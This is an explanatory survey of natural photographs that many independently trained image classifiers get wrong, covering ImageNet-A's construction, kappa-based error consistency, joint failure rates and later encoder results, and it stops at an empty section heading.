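# Natural images that many independently trained vision models get wrong

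## What counts as a shared failure, and how it is measured

One unretouched photograph in the test set ImageNet-A shows a candle. ResNet-50, a widely used program that names the main object in a picture, labels it a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the photograph contains no pumpkin or carved face. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues gathered 7,500 such photographs from sites including Flickr and iNaturalist, keeping only ones that ResNet-50 got wrong. Other programs that were not used in the selection also got most of them wrong.

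A shared natural failure is an unaltered real-world input that several independently trained models get wrong. Such failures matter because people often run more than one model in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) points out that combining models helps more when their errors are independent than when they coincide.

These models are mostly image classifiers. A classifier takes in the pixels of a picture, scores every class on a fixed list, and answers with the highest-scoring class. Engineers train it on labelled photographs, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The standard source is ImageNet, a large public collection whose most common version has 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. The usual measure of success is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's answer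 matches the image's single label.

"Independently trained" means only that the models come from separate training runs. Those runs can still share photographs, a network design (the architecture), an objective (the quantity that training is meant to minimise) and even a ready-made component to start from. For example, Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, and all sixteen had learned from ImageNet. Separate runs do not guarantee statistically independent errors, so researchers have to measure whether the errors are independent.

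### Natural errors and manufactured ones

A natural adversarial example, in the sense of Hendrycks and colleagues, is an unmodified real image that somebody selects because a model misclassifies it, although people can classify it. The word "adversarial" comes from research on attacks, where the procedure runs differently. An attacker starts with an image *x* that the model *f* correctly assigns to class *y*, and looks for a small change *η*, often too small for a person to notice, that spoils the answer:

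*f*(*x*) = *y*, but *f*(*x* + *η*) ≠ *y*.

For the candle there is no *η*. The model gets *x* itself wrong. (Hendrycks and colleagues do have an adversary of sorts in mind: someone who wants to defeat a classifier, and may submit any picture, could simply pick one that it already misreads.)

Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) had already used "natural adversarial image" in a different sense in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, for a misclassified image that an imperceptible change corrects, so that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* but *f*(*x* + *η*) = *y*. In both senses, the model misclassifies an unaltered image, whereas in an attack the alteration causes the error.

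The definition of a natural adversarial example mentions only one model, so such an image counts as a shared failure only if it transfers, meaning that it also fools models that weren't used to select it. Many shared failures involve images that were never selected for fooling a model. They appear when two models are tested on the same ordinary dataset and both get the same image wrong.

### Same image, same answer, same reason

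Two models that both misclassify the candle can share a failure in three senses. In the weakest sense, they fail on the same image but may give different answers, such as "jack-o'-lantern" and "torch". In a stronger sense, they give the same wrong answer, such as "jack-o'-lantern". In the strongest sense, they also give that answer for the same reason, such as an orange glow against a dark background. People easily infer the strongest claim from the weakest, so it is important to specify what evidence each one needs.

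To measure how often two models fail on the same images, it is enough to mark each answer right or wrong, count the images both models miss, and correct for the overlap expected by chance.

Checking whether models give the same wrong answer requires comparing the answers themselves. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, object that right-or-wrong counts discard this information, so they can't distinguish a model that mistakes bears for cats from one that mistakes bears for books. They propose a measure called misclassification agreement, which calculates how often two models' wrong labels match on the images both got wrong, then corrects for the matches expected by chance given how often each model uses each label. The correction matters because two models that each fall back on "dog" when in doubt will match fairly often by chance.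 Chance matches are much rarer when models answer in their own words. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which develops a similarity measure for language models, puts the probability of chance agreement on such answers close to zero because the set of possible answers is unlimited.

Models that give the same wrong answer do not necessarily share a reason for it. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues compare the models to students in a multiple-choice exam. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may have misunderstood the course in the same way, but the questions may also be ambiguous, which would explain why their answers agree.

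It is harder to show that models fail for the same reason, because their answers alone cannot settle it. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list through different steps but always return the same result. Similar errors are therefore a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. (Elsewhere in the same paper they describe above-chance agreement as "similar strategies", which their own caveat does not support.) Testing for a shared reason requires an experiment that changes only the suspected cause. Hendrycks and colleagues give a small example in a later version of their work. They changed the colours of an image that a classifier had labelled "banana" with high confidence, and the classifier then got it right. That is decent evidence that colour was responsible, for that image and that model. To show that two models share the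 reason, one would have to make the same change for both and see both recover, or retrain both without the suspected influence and see whether the joint errors disappear.

Much of the literature on why models fail does not show that different models fail for the same reason. The abstract of the 2021 conference version of "Natural Adversarial Examples" (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues) concludes from transfer that computer vision models have "shared weaknesses". Transfer does show that the models fail on the same images, but the explanation that they rely too much on colour, texture and background comes largely from looking at the pictures and finding a plausible cause. For example, one dragonfly was classified as a banana "presumably" because of a yellow shovel nearby. That is quite possible, but it is a hypothesis about one model, and a second model could have misclassified the same dragonfly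 for some other reason.

### Correcting for chance

Two models that make mistakes will make some of them on the same images by chance, and two good models will agree on most images because both are usually right. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper on how vision models group visual elements, notes that two observers who answer independently, each with 95% accuracy, agree on 90.5% of the items. So 90% raw agreement between two strong models is not evidence that they share failures.

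The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences for agreement between raters. Geirhos and colleagues apply it to right and wrong answers and call the result error consistency. If the two models have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors fall independently, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong should be

expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

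Kappa compares the agreement that one observes with that figure:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A value of 0 means that the models' errors overlap as much as their accuracies alone predict. A value of 1 means that the models succeed and fail on exactly the same images. A negative value means that their errors overlap less than their accuracies predict.

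For a worked example, take two models that each miss 100 of the same 1,000 test images. If their errors were independent, the second model would miss a tenth of the 100 images that the first one missed, which makes 10 joint misses. Suppose that the actual number is 68. The rest of the counts follow:

| | Observed | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 68 | 10 |
| Only the first model wrong | 32 | 90 |
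| Only the second model wrong | 32 | 90 |
| Both right | 868 | 810 |

Observed agreement is (68 + 868) / 1,000 = 0.936. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.936 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.116 / 0.18, or about 0.64.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to interpret a kappa of 0.64 when two models are equally accurate. With unequal accuracies, kappa is harder to interpret. If the second model copied the first model's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of the images and answered independently on the rest, kappa would equal that fraction. In this example, copying on 64.4% of the images would reproduce about 64.4 of the first model's 100 misses. The second model would also miss a tenth of the remaining 35.6, which adds about 3.6, for a total of 68 shared misses. Neither model actually copies the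 other, so something else must explain the overlap.

An operator of a safety system would want to know the joint failure rate before kappa. This rate is the share of inputs that two or more models all get wrong. In the example it is 6.8%, whereas independent errors would give 1%. Kappa can be high even when the joint failure rate is negligible, if both models rarely err, and it can be near zero when two poor models often fail together.

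Misclassification agreement uses the same calculation, but only on the 68 images that both models get wrong. If the models give the same wrong label for 34 of these images, the observed rate is 0.5. If each model spreads its wrong answers evenly over the same ten labels, their labels would match by chance at a rate of 0.1, and the corrected figure is (0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.44. The models in this example would share many failures and a fair number of specific mistakes, but we would not know why from these figures.

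### What could make models fail together

A common cause is a single factor that makes several models more likely to fail on the same input. Five candidates come up repeatedly, and more than one can affect the same image.

The most obvious reason models fail on the same images is shared training data. Photographs of hummingbird feeders tend to include hummingbirds, and photographs of nails tend to have wood in the background. Hendrycks and colleagues, who give both examples, found that classifiers labeled feeders as hummingbirds. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the object is called a shortcut. Every model trained on the same photographs is exposed to the same shortcuts, whatever its design.

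A shared objective or architecture could also explain shared failures. Standard training rewards a model for labeling the whole picture correctly, even if the evidence doesn't come from the object. Architecture could matter if a certain design makes some cues easier to pick up than others. These influences usually occur together. The sixteen networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared were all convolutional and all trained on ImageNet, so we can't tell from their agreement which of the two was responsible.

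Models may also share a pretrained part, since many current systems build on an existing vision encoder, the network that turns an image into the features a larger model uses. If the encoder gives two quite different pictures nearly the same features, every system that depends on those features alone will struggle to tell the pictures apart, even if the systems otherwise differ.

The remaining two candidates concern the test rather than the models, and the first is faulty labels. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test images carry the wrong label, and that two models name the object correctly in every image. The scorer will mark both models wrong on the same 50 images, so kappa will be 1. Their "wrong" answers will also match, because both are the true class. Two models that made no mistakes would therefore appear to fail on exactly the same images and give the same wrong answers.

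A count of shared errors that takes ImageNet's labels at face value will include some answers that were correct. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues had a panel of five review all 676 apparent errors that a large classifier made on 20,000 ImageNet pictures, a set that already allowed several correct labels per picture. In 298 cases (44%), the panel found that the model's answer was right or at least unclear, or that the label was at fault. Of the remaining 378 errors, about 41% were major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. An earlier hand count, in *Why Do Deep Neural Networks Still Not Recognize These Images?* (2017), found that the label was simply incorrect in 79 of 400 failures. A right answer can also be marked wrong when the label is correct. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) gives the example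 of a plane labelled "airliner", for which "wing" is also a correct answer.

The other is that some images are hard for any observer. People also tend to miss the same pictures as one another. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed human answers to photographs that had been blurred, faded or otherwise degraded. For some kinds of damage, people's errors overlapped slightly more as the pictures got moderately harder, even though people made more errors. If a photograph is so dark that the object barely shows, two models can both miss it without sharing any flaw. The definition of a natural adversarial example excludes such images by requiring that people can classify them. An ordinary test set has no such requirement, so human answers to the same pictures are needed to tell this cause from the others.

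## Test sets built from failures: ImageNet-A and its successors

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by adversarial filtering, which means keeping only the examples that a chosen model, in this case ResNet-50, gets wrong. This method is good for finding shared failures but poor for estimating how common they are. Wrong labels and unreadable photographs can also make models appear to share a weakness when they don't. ImageNet-A excludes most such pictures because graduate students spent months choosing its photographs by hand.

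### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues began by choosing 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that mistakes would be egregious, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than minor, such as confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier, which few people can tell apart. They avoided rare classes, things that had changed a lot since 2012 (the iPod), classes that often serve as a backdrop (valleys) and classes that tend to appear together, such as "bee" and "honeycomb".

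They then downloaded photographs of each class from Flickr, through the search engine DuckDuckGo, and from iNaturalist, where people post wildlife sightings. They relied on users' labels and tags to identify what each picture was meant to show. ImageNet's original test set was too small to use as the source, because some classes would have had no pictures left after the first round of filtering.

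Two versions of ResNet-50 did the filtering. Both had learned from the full ImageNet. One had extra training on the 200 chosen classes, and for the other the team simply ignored its scores for the remaining 800. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. The team deleted a photograph if either network got any crop right, or if either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. A picture therefore survived only if both networks were wrong on every crop and neither came close to the right answer. (Researchers have since tested how far zooming and cropping can rescue such pictures.)

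Some confusions, such as the one between Persian cats and lynxes, turned up far more often than others, so the team allowed at most 15 images for each. The cap makes the set more varied, but it also means that ImageNet-A doesn't show which mistakes are most common. Finally, the graduate students, who had memorised the classes, went through the shortlist and kept 7,500 clear, good-quality photographs that each showed only one of the classes.

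The dragonfly class shows how much each step removed:

| Stage | Photographs left | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | 100% |
| After the two ResNet-50s | 8,925 | 11% |
| After the cap on each confusion | 1,452 | 1.8% |
| After selection by hand | 80 | 0.1% |

The last row counts only some of the clear photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they could have picked hundreds more dragonflies with more time, but the 8,925 images that passed the filter must include some poor pictures and some wrong labels. So the share of clear dragonfly photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong by the filter's standard is at least one in a thousand and probably below 11%.

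The cap also shows that ResNet-50's errors on dragonflies were varied. With no more than 15 photographs per confusion, a shortlist of 1,452 dragonflies has to cover at least 97 different wrong classes, though ResNet-50 may well have made some of these mistakes more often than others.

### The failures carried over to other networks

Earlier research gave reason to doubt that other models would miss the same pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues point to a filtered test set for language models, on which BERT's errors did not reliably carry over even to the weaker GPT-1. They also cite research in which most manufactured adversarial examples transferred only within a single family of image models.

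Other networks also misclassified most of the photographs. Classifiers usually score 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, scored about 2%, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, scored 6.1%. Of the 27 networks that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues list in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, DeiT-base did best, at 28.2%. DeiT is a vision transformer, which relates patches of the picture to one another and uses no convolutions, so the failures persisted despite a fairly drastic change of architecture. The team estimates that the graduate students got about 90% right.

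These scores date from 2021 or earlier and are very out of date as a measure of what vision models can do, but they are still informative about how the failures of that generation overlapped. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 with the same design and training photographs as the filter model. It scored 2.17%, so the filter model's failures were not merely an accident of one training run.

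Scores this low also prove shared failure, in the weakest sense, without image-by-image records. DenseNet-121 got 2.16% of the photographs right, and VGG-19, an older convolutional network, got 2.11%. Even if they succeeded on entirely different photographs, both must have failed on at least 95.7% of the set.

After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues described recurring patterns in the mistakes. Classifiers applied some labels too broadly, using "sundial" for metal objects, "tricycle" for bicycles and even circles, and "digital clock" for keyboards and calculators. Backgrounds and nearby objects also seemed to influence the answer. Snow led to "shovel", leafy branches to "capuchin monkey", and a dumpster to "garbage truck". The team supported some of these interpretations with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the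 answer.

One of their examples is harder to explain this way. As an alligator swam through a series of frames, the classifier's answer jumped between classes with little in common. For other pictures of the same animal, it answered "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". If the classifier simply associated a watery background with one particular class, its answers should have been steadier. At least some of these failures look more like guesses among poorly fitting classes than the result of a wrong rule.

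### The same method applied to other tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues built a companion set, ImageNet-O, to test whether a classifier can detect images that belong to none of its classes. It contains 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. For instance, ImageNet has a class for triceratops, and ImageNet-O includes the similar-looking *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Ideally, a classifier would have low confidence on such images, which an operator could use as a warning.

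To test whether low confidence could serve as a warning, the team mixed these photographs with ordinary ones and measured how well it separated the two. Their metric, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 100% for perfect separation and about 16.67% for chance. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, a poor result that the filter more or less guaranteed. DeiT-base, which was not used in the filter, did not do much better, at 24.8%. These results suggest that a model may be confident even when it is wrong.

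*Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach from classifiers to object detectors, which must find each object in a scene as well as name it. Lau and colleagues used existing detectors and human annotators to find unmodified photographs in which a detector confidently reported an object that was not there or misnamed a real one. People then annotated the photographs again, using the categories of Microsoft's Common Objects in Context (MSCOCO), a standard collection for training and testing detectors. The second annotation matters because an apparent false alarm can be a real object that nobody had marked.

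The team compared detectors on this set and on MSCOCO by mean average precision, a score that rewards both finding and naming objects. The set was meant to measure worst-case performance, so a low score on it does not indicate how often a detector fails in ordinary use. A detector used to choose the photographs will inevitably do badly on them, so only detectors that were not used can provide evidence that the failures transfer to other models. NaturalBench, a later benchmark, uses natural adversarial examples to test models that answer questions about pictures.

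### How much the filter itself explains

A score as low as 2% on ImageNet-A doesn't show how much more often than chance two models fail together. Measuring that would require DenseNet-121's accuracy on all the downloaded photographs, before ResNet-50 was used to filter them. If the two networks' errors were independent, DenseNet-121 would do as well on the photographs that ResNet-50 missed as on the others. Hendrycks and colleagues report scores for the filtered set and for ordinary ImageNet, but not this baseline.

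It is easy to see how much depends on the missing number. DenseNet-121 failed on about 98% of ImageNet-A. If it would also have failed on half of the unfiltered downloads, the overlap is about twice what chance predicts. If it would have failed on a tenth of them, as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the overlap is nearly ten times what chance predicts. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since ImageNet's test photographs tend to be simple close-ups and the downloads were more of a mixture. (The hand selection complicates the comparison further, although picking clear photographs should, if anything, have helped DenseNet-121.)

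DenseNet-121 still almost certainly misses more of these images than chance would predict. If chance alone explained the result, the network would have to miss about 98% of all the downloaded images, which is not credible when it gets 90% of ordinary pictures of those classes right.

Error consistency, the kappa statistic for right and wrong answers, can't fill the gap. On a set where the filtering model is always wrong, its accuracy *p*₁ is 0, so the formula for expected agreement shrinks to

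expected agreement = 0 × *p*₂ + 1 × (1 − *p*₂) = 1 − *p*₂.

The two models agree exactly when the second one is wrong, so the observed agreement is also 1 − *p*₂. Kappa is therefore 0 for any second model that gets at least one photograph right, no matter how closely its failures match those of the filter. Measuring overlap requires some photographs that the first model gets right, and the filter has removed them all.

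*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) showed the effect of the filter more clearly. It plotted many models' ImageNet-A scores against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. The trend bent sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ordinary pictures brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. On unfiltered test sets, the initial drops in accuracy were smaller and later progress was slower. Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering does not necessarily make a test harder in any lasting way.

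The knee occurs because the filter removes every photograph that ResNet-50 classifies correctly but leaves many that it only narrowly gets wrong, so a slightly better model can classify many more of them correctly. Many of the networks that did so badly on ImageNet-A were about as good as ResNet-50, or worse.

The models of that period largely failed on the same photographs. This overlap produces both the transfer and the knee, so the low scores should not be dismissed as an artefact. AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, recognises plenty of ordinary photographs but got only 1.77% of ImageNet-A right. If its errors had been unrelated to ResNet-50's, it would have kept most of its usual accuracy.

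### Attempts at repair

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested ways to raise the scores, using the newly trained ResNet-50, which scored 2.17%, as the baseline. Three of their trials changed the training data.

The first network was pretrained on Places365, a collection of labelled scenes. Earlier research had suggested that networks trained on scenes develop more filters that respond to objects and fewer that respond to textures, so this network might have made different mistakes. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, it scored 1.56% on ImageNet-A. This result doesn't rule out the training data as the cause, because the network could have learned the usual shortcuts during fine-tuning.

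Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million pictures in some 21,000 classes, helped more. It raised accuracy by 9 points, to 11.41%, using roughly ten times as much labelled data.

The team then fine-tuned the baseline network on 80% of ImageNet-A, but it still scored below 2% on the remaining 20%. If all the photographs were hard for the same reason, 6,000 examples should have been enough for the network to learn it. The photographs are probably hard in many different ways, which fits the dragonflies and their 97 or more wrong classes. But 6,000 photographs is only about 30 per class, which may be too few for a network to learn much.

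Altering the training images helped little. The best method, CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another, reached 7.3% accuracy. Repainting the photographs in the style of artworks, which makes texture a less reliable cue, added 0.13 percentage points. Adversarial training, which makes a network more resistant to manufactured attacks, lowered accuracy to 1.68%.

Changing the architecture seemed to help more. Res2Net-50, a modified ResNet-50, scored 14.59% on ImageNet-A, and a larger Res2Net scored 22.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were a promising path to robustness. But the knee may explain these gains, since these architectures are also more accurate on ordinary pictures, and a small advantage there becomes a large one on ImageNet-A. Across their whole collection of models, Taori and colleagues found that changing the architecture added little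 robustness beyond what the higher ordinary accuracy would predict.

### Why synthetic robustness seldom carried over

Before test sets like ImageNet-A, most research on robustness used synthetic changes, such as noise, blur, fog or adversarial perturbations added to existing photographs. Taori and colleagues asked whether models that cope with such changes also cope with new, unaltered photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 natural and synthetic conditions.

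They took care to separate robustness from plain accuracy. Suppose that one model falls from 80% on the usual test to 75% on new photographs, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The model that ends at 76% has the better score, but it also lost far more on the way. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, *β*, that predicts a model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the usual ones, using only models without special robustness training. A model's effective robustness *ρ* is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

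*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*)),

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the usual test and acc₂ its accuracy on the new photographs.

By this measure, robustness to image corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with robustness on ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs that imitates the original ImageNet test. Robustness to manufactured attacks had almost no correlation with it (−0.05). Many methods that looked effective in earlier papers had only made models more accurate overall.

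The rest of the explanation is probably that blur and noise are exact operations on pixels, which a network can learn to ignore, while new photographs differ in composition, lighting and the objects themselves, in ways that nobody has written down as a formula. Learning to recognize objects through artificial fog does not teach a network to recognize a dragonfly next to a yellow shovel. Models trained with blurred or brightened pictures showed no substantial effective robustness on new photographs, even though these were the corruptions that best predicted natural robustness.

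One exception was adversarial training, which improved effective robustness to the small differences between neighbouring video frames by an average of 6.7 points on one test, although those models usually lost more accuracy than they gained. Another was a combination of two synthetic methods, which gained 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of sculptures, paintings and other renditions.

More training data was the only remedy that helped on several natural tests, and in 2020 its effect looked small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data reduced the accuracy loss from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. One network trained on 300 million pictures did slightly worse than expected from its accuracy on the original ImageNet test. Taori and colleagues thought further progress would probably need new algorithmic ideas.

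### The scores since then

Scores on ImageNet-A, at least, rose much faster than those results would suggest. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, April 2025) reported 92.6% for its largest vision encoder, G. Several encoders from other groups had also passed 90%.

Bolya and colleagues tested their encoders zero-shot, meaning without training on ImageNet's labels. Such an encoder has learned from pictures and their captions, and it classifies a photograph by picking the class name whose text features match it best. Other groups prefer a linear probe, in which they freeze the encoder and train a single layer on ImageNet to turn its features into classes. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a linear-probe score of 88.9% for an encoder trained on Facebook and Instagram posts. It lists other encoders for comparison, including Franca and DINOv3 (*DINOv3*,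 2025), which both learned from pictures without labels or captions.

| Encoder | Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder G | Zero-shot | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Perception Encoder L | Zero-shot | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| Perception Encoder B | Zero-shot | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| Xray-Visual | Linear probe | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| DINOv3 | Linear probe | 88.4% | 86.9% |
| Franca | Linear probe | 84.8% | 56.5% |

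The steep relation that Taori and colleagues found still holds. DINOv3 and Franca are 3.6 points apart on ordinary ImageNet and 30.4 points apart on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A is no longer hard for the best encoders, but it remains hard for many that score nearly as well on ordinary photographs.

Later models label most of these photographs correctly, so those photographs cannot have been unreadable or mislabeled. The older networks' shared failures on them had to do with the networks and their training.

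It is harder to say which part of the training accounts for the improvement, because today's encoders differ from ResNet-50 in almost everything, including size, data, objective and architecture. The three Perception Encoders offer a somewhat cleaner comparison. All of them were trained on the same 5.4 billion captioned images, and Bolya and colleagues then trained the two smaller ones, B and L, to imitate the largest, G. B still fails on 37.6% of ImageNet-A, while G fails on only 7.4%, so sharing G's data and learning to imitate it were not enough to close the gap. B has about a twentieth of G's parameters, takes images at 224 pixels a side rather than 448, and was trained for less time. Any of these differences could account for the gap.

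A comparison between the two test methods points back towards ImageNet's own photographs. Three encoders appear both in Bolya and colleagues' zero-shot results and in Mishra and colleagues' list of linear probes:

| Encoder | ImageNet, zero-shot | ImageNet, probe | ImageNet-A, zero-shot | ImageNet-A, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder G | 85.4% | 89.3% | 92.6% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2, size g | 85.0% | 89.1% | 90.5% | 84.6% |
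| EVA-CLIP 18B | 83.8% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 81.6% |

In each case, the layer trained on ImageNet scores about 4 points higher than the class names on ordinary ImageNet, but 3.6 to 5.9 points lower on ImageNet-A. One would expect this if ImageNet's photographs contain shortcuts that help on its own test and mislead elsewhere. If so, part of the original shared weakness came from the shared training set. But the figures come from separate evaluations, not a designed experiment, and the image sizes differed for two of the three encoders, so this is only a hint.

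Differences in method can be larger than the effects being measured. Mishra and colleagues report 68.6% on ImageNet-A for an encoder of the same design and size, 20 points below its linear-probe score, when they test it zero-shot as part of MMEB, a suite of tests for general-purpose encoders. Image size also affects scores. *DINOv3* reports that a small, conventionally trained network fell from 44.5% to 27.1% on ObjectNet, another collection of unusual photographs, when the input grew from 256 to 512 pixels a side. A network of the same design that had learned from DINOv3 improved from 52.6% to 58.7%.

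People who build encoders also now know the benchmark in advance. Bolya and colleagues tuned their training recipe to raise the average score on six test sets, including ImageNet-A. They kept the data and computing budget fixed, so the tuning shows that choices such as the final image size and the batch size can improve robustness on their own. But because of this tuning, their scores probably slightly overstate how well the encoder would do on a set that nobody had optimised for. ImageNet-A's photographs were also public on the web for years before anyone trained these encoders on billions of web pictures, so some of them may have been in the training data.

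When scores are this high, accuracy alone no longer shows whether two models fail on the same photographs. When two networks each got 2% right, nearly all their failures had to overlap. Perception Encoder G now misses about 555 of the 7,500 photographs and SigLIP 2 at size g misses about 710, so they could share all 555 failures or none. Only a comparison of their answers, photograph by photograph, would show how many they share. Some of the remaining failures may well come from ambiguous photographs or bad labels, since the graduate students got an estimated 10% wrong.

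## Ordinary test sets: how often models miss the same images

To measure how often models miss the same images, researchers run many models on a test set not filtered for failures and record which models get each image right. They can then count the images that two models both miss, or that every model misses. They usually use ImageNet's validation set, which contains 50,000 photographs that the models did not see in training, 50 for each class. ImageNet-A is unsuitable because its filter removed every photograph that ResNet-50 got right.

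### Sixty-six classifiers, compared in pairs

One of the larger counts of shared errors comes from a study of test set reuse. Researchers had tested new models on the same ImageNet photographs for years, and some worried that the field was picking models that happened to suit those photographs and would do worse on others. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argued that reuse does less harm than theory predicts because the models are so similar.

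One study compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet, ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks, on unaltered photographs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

These averages allow a rough estimate of the joint failure rate. The mean accuracy was 75.6%. Two models with exactly that accuracy and 85% agreement would both miss about 17% of the photographs, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. The second model would miss about 69% of the photographs that the first one missed. (Actual pairs varied, since AlexNet is much weaker than the rest.)

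Similarity between models makes it safer to reuse a test set. A model can score above its true accuracy because the test set happens to suit it. If two models succeed and fail on nearly the same images, a test set that suits one will usually suit the other, so testing the second adds little risk of a misleading score. By the standard calculation, researchers could test about 257,000 models of average accuracy and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Allowing for similarity raises that number roughly fourfold. The same overlap makes a second model less useful for catching the first one's mistakes.

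### Networks and people on altered pictures

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann's study of error consistency is the usual reference for the claim that networks fail alike, and most of its pictures were altered. Geirhos and colleagues tested their sixteen convolutional networks on three kinds of artificial picture, for which they also had answers from ten people:

| Pictures | How they differ from photographs | Number |
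|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | One object's shape with another's surface texture | 1,280 |
| Edges | Line drawings made by an edge detector | 160 |
| Silhouettes | Outlines filled in with black | 160 |

A fourth set was ordinary ImageNet photographs, which only two people classified. Everyone saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 broad categories, such as "car" or "dog". For the networks, the team averaged the scores of the ImageNet classes in each category.

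On all three altered sets, the networks agreed with one another about which pictures were hard more than people did. On the cue-conflict pictures, for example, kappa was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, even though CORnet-S has loops designed to imitate the primate visual system. Kappa averaged 0.33 between two people and only 0.07 between ResNet-50 and a person.

The highest kappa, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on the line drawings, even though the networks come from different families and have 121 and 18 layers. Both did poorly, with DenseNet-121 getting 24% of the drawings right and ResNet-18 getting 20%. The high kappa means that they recognised nearly the same drawings.

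The ordinary photographs were much less informative because people and networks both got about 96% of them right, which left few errors to compare. More accurate networks agreed slightly less with the two people, but I would put little weight on a trend based on two people and a handful of mistakes.

 

The finding that networks resemble one another more than people do comes from tests on altered pictures. For natural photographs, the better evidence comes from comparing models only with other models.

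### Always right or always wrong

High overlap between pairs of models doesn't show whether the whole group fails on the same photographs. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) counted the photographs in ImageNet's unaltered validation set that every model got right and those that every model got wrong.

They began with 13 variants of ResNet-18. Each variant changed one ingredient, such as the architecture, the learning rate, the order of the training photographs, or merely the small random differences in how graphics chips carry out the calculations. Accuracy ranged from 65.9% to 71.5%, with a mean of 69.05%. The table sets the result beside two imaginary extremes:

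| | All 13 right | Some right, some wrong | All 13 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 48.2% | 37.5% | 14.3% |
| Independent errors, equally hard images | 0.8% | 99.2% | almost 0% |
| The image alone decides | 69.05% | 0% | 30.95% |

The 14.3% amounts to about 7,150 photographs. If errors were independent and all images were equally hard, the expected number would be less than one. A typical variant missed about 31% of the photographs, so nearly half of its errors were on photographs that all 13 variants missed.

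Kappa between variants was about 0.7 no matter which ingredient changed. Changing the architecture made little more difference than the randomness of the chips. Meding and colleagues found similarly high values on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and on an artificial dataset they generated, so the pattern is not limited to ImageNet.

The 13 variants were all closely related, so the team repeated the count with 11 models chosen to be as different as possible. They included a vision transformer, a network trained without labels, one trained to resist attacks, one that processes only small patches of the picture, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures with captions. Even so, 46.0% of the photographs were "trivial" and 11.5% "impossible". This count was a little looser than the one for the 13 variants because it allowed one model to differ from the rest. Both shares also depend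 on the models' accuracy, because the number of photographs that every model in a group misses can't exceed the number its most accurate model misses.

Meding and colleagues then removed the trivial and impossible photographs and recalculated kappa on the rest. Kappa fell sharply, and for many pairs of models it came close to zero. They conclude that the high agreement comes from the dataset and hides real differences between the models.

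They add that the fall is not a trivial result of the removal, since two models could still agree on the photographs that remain. That is true, but the removal does lower kappa. With only two models, deleting every photograph that both get right or both get wrong would leave only disagreements. With 11 or 13 models the effect is much weaker, though it doesn't vanish. The experiment also deletes the photographs on which a second model would not help. Whether the dataset is to blame for those photographs depends on what they show.

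### How far to trust a kappa

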